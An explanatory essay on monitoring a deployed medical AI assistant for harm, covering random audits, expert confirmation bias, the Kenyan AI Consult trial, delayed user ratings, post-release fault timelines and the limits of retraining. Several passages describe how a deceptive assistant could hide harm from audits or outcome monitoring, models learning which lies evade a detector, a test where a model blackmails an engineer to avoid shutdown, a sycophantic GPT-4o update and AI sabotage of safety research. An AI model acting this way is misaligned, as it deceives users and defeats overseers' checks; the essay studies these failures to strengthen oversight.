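Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, solve this with a betting argument. For each possible rate of harm, a hypothetical bettor starts with $1 and bets against that rate as the verdicts come in. If the rate is the true one, the bets are fair, so the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The method discards a rate once its bettor reaches $20 and keeps the rest. With at least 95 per cent probability it never discards the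 true rate, so the operator can check the results every day and stop at any time.

The method also uses several cheap AI judges to decide how likely each case is to go to a human. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, a model's preferences matched people's about 62 per cent of the time. Estimating that rate with an interval 10 percentage points wide took about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. An interval that wide would be useless for a harm that occurs in 1 per cent of cases, so the saving may not carry over to rare harms.

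More important for safety, the intervals still contained the true rate at least as often as promised when the judges were bad, because the guarantee depends on the random selection and not on the judges. Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations by shifting all the judges' scores in one direction, making their errors highly correlated, and having them all fail together on about 8 per cent of items. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for comparing an updated model with its predecessor. Experts label only the cases where the two versions disagree, since the others can't change the difference between them. A biased or even adversarial judge can waste some of the budget, but the intervals will still contain the true difference as often as promised.

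In one simulation by Gao and colleagues, auditing more heavily where the AI judges disagreed gave markedly worse estimates than auditing every case at the same rate. Disagreement between the judges is a reason to check that particular answer, but it poorly predicts where the human verdict is uncertain.

A deceptive assistant could exploit unequal chances of selection. If it could tell which answers had only a 0.5 per cent chance of audit, it could put its harmful advice in those. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would depend on a handful of audited cases, each counted as 200 answers. Raising the minimum chance reduces this problem but requires more audits. The betting method also assumes that the rate stays the same, so the operator should restart the estimate after every update to the model.

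### Do the experts find the truth?

All of this treats the expert's verdict as ground truth, or close to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI. They first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This evidence is indirect, because hard questions may also lead to longer conversations.

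Such a strategy can look like good oversight even when the person catches errors only on questions they could already answer. Suppose they know the answers to 40 per cent of the questions, and the model is right on 75 per cent of the rest. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85 per cent. The person will catch fewer errors as the model improves.

In the main experiment, people had more time and better means of checking. The researchers gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how confident they were in each option, then saw an answer from GPT-4, whose answers they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a final judgement after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools.

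The participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Their final answers were right 73 to 74 per cent of the time, and GPT-4's were right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting everything it wrote. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve their accuracy. Domain experts later judged that, where GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right one.

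Many participants explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as evidence that it was right. But a layperson who searches for 20 minutes may well find nothing that contradicts a wrong answer about surgery.

These were lay people judging an old model with simple methods, and the researchers warn that the effect may be weaker in experts. A pharmacist knows far more about doses than a freelancer knows about Lojban, but pharmacists also meet cases outside their experience, where they face the same temptation. Expertise in the subject does not guarantee success either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors did not reliably tell corrupted research from sound work.

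The audit procedure already partly addresses this problem, because a pharmacist who works out a dose from the patient's record before seeing the assistant's advice has no answer to confirm. The participants in the experiment did record a first opinion, but they did their research only after seeing GPT-4's answer. Operators can also keep reviewers from knowing whether AI was involved, as a trial in Kenyan clinics did. Working from scratch takes longer than reading a finished answer. It also suits questions with one right dose better than those with several acceptable treatments, where the pharmacist eventually has to read the assistant's reasoning and decide whether it is sound.

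Human reviewers also differ from one another and even from their own earlier judgements, according to Ye and colleagues, who recommend averaging several judgements. The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many harmful cases they miss. Suppose two pharmacists read the same 1,000 cases separately and each finds eight harmful ones, six of them the same. Each has found six of the other's eight, which suggests a sensitivity of 75 per cent and a total of 8 × 8/6, or about 11 harmful cases. This estimate assumes that they miss cases independently. If both learned the same outdated guideline, they will miss the same cases and the true total will be higher.

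Slant shows only across many answers, so the operator has to ask the pharmacists to list all the products that would have done equally well, then count how often the assistant chose each manufacturer over the whole sample. A random sample suits this because its proportions reflect those of the log.

A deceptive assistant can't influence which cases the operator draws, but it can produce harms that the pharmacists are less likely to notice. If they recognised only 20 per cent of these harms, the operator would need 1,497 audits instead of 373 for the same chance of finding one. Tests with planted mistakes would not reveal the lower recognition rate, because the planted mistakes would be easier to spot. The assistant could also cause harm very rarely. If one answer in a million were disastrous, the operator would need about three million audits for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, even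 if the auditors recognised every disastrous answer they saw.

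## Can harm be detected from its later consequences?

A pharmacist who audits the medication assistant can count only the harm that a pharmacist would recognise. Outcome monitoring can reveal harm that no expert would spot by reading the answers. If patients who follow the assistant's advice end up in hospital more often than similar patients who never used it, something is wrong. But patients end up in hospital for many other reasons too, so a modest amount of harm is hard to detect.

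### What the operator needs

The operator can detect harm from its later consequences only if somebody records them, for example as a hospital admission or a second visit for the same complaint. A patient who feels slightly worse for a month and tells nobody leaves no record.

The operator also has to link each outcome to the advice that came before it. A clinic that keeps both in one record system can do this easily, but a company that runs a medication app usually can't access hospital files. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor and document AI systems in use, and concluded that existing tools rarely connect warning signs during operation with the model's history and the people responsible for it.

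Even complete linked records show little about harm without a comparison group. If 2,000 of 100,000 users go to hospital, the operator has to know how many would have gone anyway. People who ask an assistant about their drugs may be sicker than people who don't, or younger, or less able to see a doctor. Randomly assigning people to groups removes such differences on average. The groups must also be large enough for the operator to tell a real difference from chance.

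### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. As a clinician fills in the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested whether patients did better when their clinician had the tool.

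The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool and left 51 without it. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, reviewed each reported event.

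Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish an effect in either direction.

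The adjustment probably turned a slightly higher failure rate into a lower one because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 1,088 and 401. In an invented example, a clinic with sicker patients has failure rates of 3 per cent with the tool and 4 per cent without, and a second clinic has rates of 0.8 and 1 per cent. The tool does better at both clinics. But if 3,000 of the 4,000 patients in the tool group attend the first clinic, and only 1,000 of the 4,000 in the other group do, the overall rates are 2.45 per cent with the tool and 1.75 per cent without. Random assignment makes such imbalances unlikely in very large trials, but they can occur with only 103 clinicians. An operator who compared only the raw totals could mistake a helpful tool for a harmful one,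 or the reverse.

Experts who read the records saw a clearer difference. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. The odds of a more favourable rating for the treatment plan were 71 per cent higher when the clinician had the tool, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

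The panel also read 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The patients' outcomes did not reveal these. An independent review linked none of the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths in the trial to the tool. One explanation is that clinicians could reject bad advice, and they fully followed only 19.5 per cent of the red alerts in the sample. A patient who asks the medication assistant directly has no clinician to reject bad advice for them.

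### Many errors leave no trace in the outcome

An earlier study of AI Consult found the same contrast between decisions and outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, where about half the clinicians had the tool. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which involved AI. In the main part of the study, they found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

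Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60 per cent of patients had no outcome data, and those who didn't answer the phone may have fared differently from those who did.

The reported figures imply that physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it, but only about 4 per cent of patients failed to improve. Some of these errors were probably matters of opinion, since two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. Many real errors would also not show up in patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, explained in the University of Birmingham statement that much of primary care deals with common conditions that often clear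 up by themselves. A patient with a cold who receives a useless antibiotic will usually recover, and the visit will be recorded as a success.

Some outcomes look better when care is worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. The researchers suggest that patients who got the medicine they wanted felt their visit had met their needs. An operator who counted visits elsewhere as failures would have rated inappropriate prescribing as an improvement.

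### How many patients it takes

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes in the two groups. The factor 7.84 gives the operator an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small effect takes very large groups. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,800 patients per group to detect, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, the raw difference in the AI Consult trial, takes about 80,600.

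Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, so it had about 4,700 patients in each group. They also raised the required number by half because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The same adjustment would raise 80,600 to about 121,000. Hospitalisation and death are rarer still, and simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

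Expert reviewers need far fewer cases because the errors they look for are much more common. By the same formula, detecting a drop in diagnostic errors from 35 to 29 per cent takes roughly 1,000 visits per group. Detecting a difference between 4.3 and 3.8 per cent in the share of patients not feeling better would take about 24,400 visits per group, but Korom and colleagues had outcome data for fewer than 8,000.

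The same calculation applies to the medication assistant. Suppose that each of its 100,000 monthly answers goes to a different patient, and that 2 per cent of patients would need urgent care within two weeks anyway. The effect of the 1,000 harmful answers depends on how many of them cause an extra urgent visit.

| Harmful answers that cause an extra urgent visit | Rate of urgent visits with the assistant | Patients needed per group |
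|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 3,800 |
| Half | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| One in five | 2.2% | 80,600 |
| One in ten | 2.1% | 315,000 |

If the operator withheld the assistant from half of these patients to form a control group, detecting the harm in the last row would take more than six months. By then the operator would probably have changed the model.

Tracking a more specific outcome can make harm much easier to detect. Suppose the harmful advice mostly causes internal bleeding, and only 0.1 per cent of patients would otherwise go to hospital for it. Two extra cases per 1,000 patients would raise the rate to 0.3 per cent, and detecting that increase takes about 7,800 patients per group instead of 80,600. This kind of monitoring has found problems with medicines. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024) notes that trials after approval and real-world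 data, such as those from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s Sentinel system, have revealed many safety problems and led to drug withdrawals.

A language model is harder to monitor this way than a single drug, because it can give wrong advice about any drug. The operator would have to track many specific outcomes, each affected by only a small part of the harm. Tracking 50 outcomes at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would also produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the model were harmless.

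### Advice that changes its own results

An operator might instead check whether the model's predictions come true, but this check can miss harm that occurs when people act on the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts who will live at least six months, and treats only the patients predicted to live that long. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have gained most from it.

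An example with invented numbers shows how this harm can go unnoticed. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours survived six months. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. Their survival drops to 20 per cent, and overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Yet the model's AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because more of the patients it expected to die now do so without treatment.

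Conversely, a helpful model can look less accurate once doctors use it. If it flags patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors successfully treat them, the predicted heart attacks don't occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for their simplified setting: if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model was useless for their decisions, because using it did not change outcomes.

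In the radiotherapy example, a randomised control group would expose the harm, since the operator would see 40 per cent survival against 50 per cent in the control group. But a control group doesn't help if the advice changes what gets recorded. Suppose the medication assistant wrongly tells patients that their dizziness is a normal side effect and needs no doctor. They make fewer visits than the control group, so the assistant appears to be keeping them well. The AI Consult trial partly avoided this problem because the researchers phoned patients whether or not they came back.

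### Asking people before and after they know the result

User ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, but their value depends on when people give them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping adviser that could see the features of three products, such as a television's resolution. The customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored the true utility of each decision as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked what the customer required. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

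In the first version of the training, a larger language model played the customer and compared conversations with the adviser as soon as they ended. The researchers trained the adviser to produce the kind of conversation the simulated customer preferred. Satisfaction rose steadily, but true utility fell below zero. In one case, the adviser claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did.

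In the second version, the simulated customer learned how the purchase turned out before giving feedback. Satisfaction and true utility rose together. The outcomes were simulated, but they didn't depend on what the adviser said, so the adviser could not improve its ratings by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be ethically difficult.

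They then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained advisers. Each person rated the adviser after deciding, and again after learning whether any product they had bought met the requirement.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
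| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Later ratings clearly distinguished the two advisers, while immediate ratings did not. An operator can collect later ratings without any retraining, by asking users a few weeks after the conversation instead of at its end. The method works best when the result is easy to see, as it is with a television's resolution but often isn't with medical advice.

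### Complaints as a warning sign

OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in standard tests and that a small group of users who tried it in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably made the flattery worse. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had a comparison group and could link each model to its ratings, but it used approval as its outcome measure.

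Once everyone had the update, the company saw within a weekend, from user feedback and other signals, that something was wrong. Anthropic's faults generally took longer to fix. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes technical faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Anthropic's coding assistant worse in spring 2026.

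| Fault | Began | Company began to reverse or fix it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in Claude's output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| A software bug disrupted Claude's choice of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9–10 |
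| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| An instruction to write less made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

In August 2025, the routing fault at first affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, close to the 1 per cent rate of harm in the invented deployment. Users began reporting problems early in the month, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not investigate until late August. On 29 August, an unrelated change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share affected reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

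The 2026 case was similar. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the faults. In its tests, reducing the model's reasoning had lowered quality slightly, but users minded more than the company expected. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and the 3 per cent drop showed up only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

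InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 files of recorded sessions and found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. It also quotes a user's warning that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the model directly, but that in automated pipelines the damage stays hidden until several tasks later.

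These cases suggest that complaints can reveal problems that a company's tests miss. But these faults were relatively easy to notice. Programmers can see when code fails, and each fault began on a particular day, so users could compare the model with how it had worked the week before. If the medication assistant had given the same wrong dose since its launch, users would have no earlier, correct answers to compare it with, and most would not know that the dose was wrong.

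### Control groups and private records

Using a control group means withholding something that might help. In Korom and colleagues' study, AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians in the control group so that the researchers could see what it would have advised. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing one of those clinicians. The tool had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. An infant died in the group with the tool early in the study, when the alerts did not yet appear reliably.

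The clinics ran the comparison because nobody knew whether the tool saved lives, and one death isn't enough evidence that it does. But once a system is generating warnings about real patients, it is hard to justify leaving the most serious ones unread. The researchers could have sent those to a senior doctor, though this would have made the two groups more alike. A staggered rollout is another compromise, because people waiting for the tool serve as a control group until they receive it.

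When a tool may be harmful, the people who receive it bear the risk. The AI Consult trial had an independent safety board that reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. With 500 patients in each group, though, an effect had to be very large, such as a rise in treatment failures from 2 per cent to more than 5 per cent, for the board to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

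Privacy rules also limit what operators can learn. Anthropic reported that the faults of 2025 were harder to reproduce because its controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The medication assistant's operator would have to link conversations to medical records, which are among the most sensitive data people have. Asking for consent solves part of the problem, but the people who agree may not be representative. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients had agreed to the clinics' general consent form in only 78 per cent of eligible visits.

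### Harm that nobody attributes

Outcome monitoring can show that an assistant is doing harm without showing whom it harmed. If the assistant raises urgent visits from 2 to 3 per cent, it caused about one in three of them. With a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, it caused about one in eleven, and a doctor who sees one of these patients has good reason to blame the illness. Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as they can in an audit. If urgent visits among 500 children rise from 2 to 10 per cent, the rate for all 100,000 patients increases only from 2.00 to 2.04 per cent.

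Systems that rely on people to report harm regularly run into this problem of attribution. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports to the FDA about 823 medical devices that use AI and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 per cent of them. None of the reports included the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Two recorded a death, but neither description connected the death to the device. Babic and colleagues point out that even when a device did contribute to a death, its AI component may not have been responsible.

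The lack of reports about most AI devices is weak evidence that they are safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2 per cent of AI devices had reported adverse events after reaching the market, while 5.8 per cent had been recalled, so at least some of the recalled devices had no reported adverse events.

Few developers plan to look for harm more actively. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They discuss tools that predict or diagnose, and leave out language models because monitoring is an unsolved problem even for these simpler tools. AI Consult fell outside the remit of Kenya's medical device regulator, so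 Penda and outside researchers collected the evidence about its outcomes voluntarily.

Outcome monitoring can detect a slip, a learned misconception or a deliberate lie equally well if each causes the same recorded harm. It can miss slant entirely, because if the assistant favours one of two equally good products, patients do no worse and the bias shows up in sales figures instead. A deceptive assistant could also choose harms that rarely reach the records, for example by spreading them over many common complaints or by discouraging patients from seeing a doctor. Or it could choose slow harms, since a drug that damages the kidneys over two years would look harmless in a trial that follows patients for 14 days.

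## Does finding harm late still help?

Random audits and outcome monitoring usually reveal harmful advice only after patients have followed it. Finding it then can still protect future patients, and sometimes the operator can also undo the harm already done. Late discovery helps much less when one mistake can kill, or when other people have based large decisions on the bad advice.

### The cost of delay

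The harm done before a correction depends on three quantities:

harm = volume × harmful rate × time to detect and repair

Suppose the medication assistant favours one manufacturer without good reason in 0.1 per cent of its 100,000 monthly answers, and the operator takes three months to find and fix this. By then the slant has affected 100,000 × 0.001 × 3 = 300 people. It would have affected 1,200 in a year, so fixing it after three months spares 900.

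The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted between 3 and 34 days before the companies began to fix them. An assistant that gives 1,000 harmful answers a month would give 100 to 1,100 of them during delays of that length.

Rarer harms take longer to find, but they don't necessarily affect more people first. Suppose pharmacists audit a random 300 of the 100,000 answers an assistant gives each month, and recognise 80 per cent of the harmful ones they read. They have a 0.24 per cent chance of catching any particular harmful answer, so the assistant will give about 417 harmful answers on average by the time they catch one, however common the harm is. That takes about 12 days at 1,000 harmful answers a month, and about four months at 100 a month. Doubling the number of audited answers halves the average number of harmful answers given before detection. The assistant may give more harmful answers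 while the fault is being repaired, and that number does grow with the monthly rate of harm.

### When retraining is enough

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which finding harm late is good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can never matter much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

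The formal version imagines a system that makes T decisions. The most that any single decision can cost is ρ, and k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T

Going from 10,000 decisions to a million raises this limit on the total loss tenfold, but the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, so the limit on the average loss falls to a tenth. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, roughly the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but his reasons are informal.

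Under this assumption, nobody has to anticipate every change in the inputs. For example, when a new drug comes onto the market, the assistant may give bad advice about it for a while. Random samples will soon include questions about the drug, auditors will correct the wrong answers, and retraining on the corrections will improve the assistant's advice.

Hidden motives also matter less in a low-stakes setting. A model might behave well in testing and plan to misbehave later, but it would have no decisive opportunity to wait for. Its first harmful answers would do little damage, some would turn up in the samples, and retraining would then work against whatever had produced them.

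Both arguments require somebody to recognise the bad answers. Christiano designed the low-stakes setting to isolate that problem, and did not expect the low-stakes assumption to hold in general. It holds only if no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, but many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers are abrupt and irreversible. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes world, things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

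### Three mistakes found three months late

The slant towards one manufacturer fits the low-stakes setting well. If each of the 300 patients paid an extra $10, the operator can look them up in the log, explain the mistake and refund them $3,000 in total. Retraining the model then protects everyone who asks later.

Finding a fatal prescription late cannot save the patient. If one answer in 100,000 leads to a death, an assistant that gives 300,000 answers in three months will cause about three deaths in that time. Retraining it afterwards may prevent later deaths. To prevent the first three, the operator has to stop the assistant from making such decisions alone, for example by having a pharmacist approve every prescription for a drug that is deadly at the wrong dose. This reduces ρ, the harm from a single bad decision, but the pharmacist also has to spend time on many prescriptions that were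 fine.

The hardest case is a flawed safety study. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI system that does research inside an AI company could count as low-stakes. In the sketch, the system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one to two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The developers train the system with rewards from debates, in which two copies of it argue over whether an answer is true and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The debates and retraining continue while the system is in use.

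The argument assumes that sabotage requires many bad actions, such as faking data or running a misleading experiment. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being bad. If sabotage requires ten bad actions, the chance of at least that many in one run is about one in 9 million. If it requires only two, the chance is 26 per cent. The calculation would not hold for a system that saved its bad actions for a single run, because those actions would not be independent.

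Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails where a few bad actions can do great harm, and they don't think current techniques support a strong version of it even when the stakes are low. A safety study can easily be one of those high-stakes cases. If a company releases a new model because a flawed study found it safe, retraining the system that wrote the study won't recall the model or undo what it has done.

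### When audit findings become training data

After an audit, the operator will want to train the assistant on the pharmacists' corrections. This makes the errors the pharmacists recognise rarer, but the ones they miss remain because nobody corrects them.

Suppose the pharmacists recognise 800 of the 1,000 harmful answers each month, and the other 200 are of kinds they always miss. After the assistant is retrained, they find 90 per cent fewer errors. The table compares two explanations. Either the assistant has stopped making those errors, or half of them have changed into forms the pharmacists miss.

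| Harmful answers a month | Before retraining | Errors removed | Half of them hidden instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists would recognise | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Pharmacists would miss | 200 | 200 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 640 |
| Share they would recognise | 80% | 29% | 13% |

The audits show a tenfold improvement in both cases, but actual harm has fallen by a factor of 3.6 in one and 1.6 in the other. Retraining was worth doing in both cases, though it has also made a clean audit much weaker evidence of safety.

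In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training removes lies and when it hides them. In one of their examples, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the model's instructions record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The model can admit this or deny it. A detector that reads the model's internal activity flags suspected lies. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

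If the model couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss, lying would earn 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points on average, where p is the share of lies caught. Honesty would earn more once p exceeded one-third. But models that learned by trying out answers found out which lies got through, so more than 85 per cent of their answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 75 per cent of lies. One of them opened every answer with the same cautious wording.

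Training with a more sensitive detector, which caught 95 per cent of lies, produced a model that lied much less often, in 8 per cent of its answers. Models trained on fixed pairs of answers, rather than on answers they generated themselves, also deceived in under 25 per cent of answers at realistic detection rates. The experiments used small models, one dataset and simulated human raters, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other systems.

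Training can also improve a test result without much improving the model, even if the model isn't trying to evade anything. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar invented dilemmas. When the training used carefully written example responses, misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 to about 3 per cent, but separate automated audits did not show less misalignment. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

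Examples in which the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. Training on them matched the best results on the test with 28 times less text, and the model also did better on an automated audit. Similarly, teaching the medication assistant how to work out a dose from a patient's kidney function might help more than showing it a list of corrected doses.

### Tasks that experts judge badly

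More skilled pharmacists would recognise more of the assistant's errors, and patients' outcomes might reveal some that every pharmacist misses. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers work where such remedies are much weaker. Three of the four researchers also helped write the debate-based sketch.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI systems research how to make the next generation of AI safe. The research produces an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research is scheming.

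The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding what to conclude from an experiment. A company can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the dangerous case.

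Combining the results is also difficult. If ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together may be 10 per cent. A reader commenting on the paper's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compares this to the pricing of credit before 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to default together from years in which house prices had only risen.

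Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers are bad at spotting. Some mistakes will also be unfamiliar. For example, an AI system might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Because the AI systems share weights, training data and training methods, the same mistake can recur across many studies. Reviewers will also have far more studies to read, and may eventually encounter arguments that no person can follow.

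In most of science, later work exposes errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades without causing serious harm. In AI safety, people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after the deployed model had done irreversible damage.

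Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI systems have to do these hard-to-judge tasks well the first time, and that training on human approval won't achieve this. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people judge well and hope that the skill transfers, but someone would have to judge the hard tasks to check whether it had. Developers could instead split a hard task into easier parts, as debate does. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't recombine parts well when their errors are correlated.

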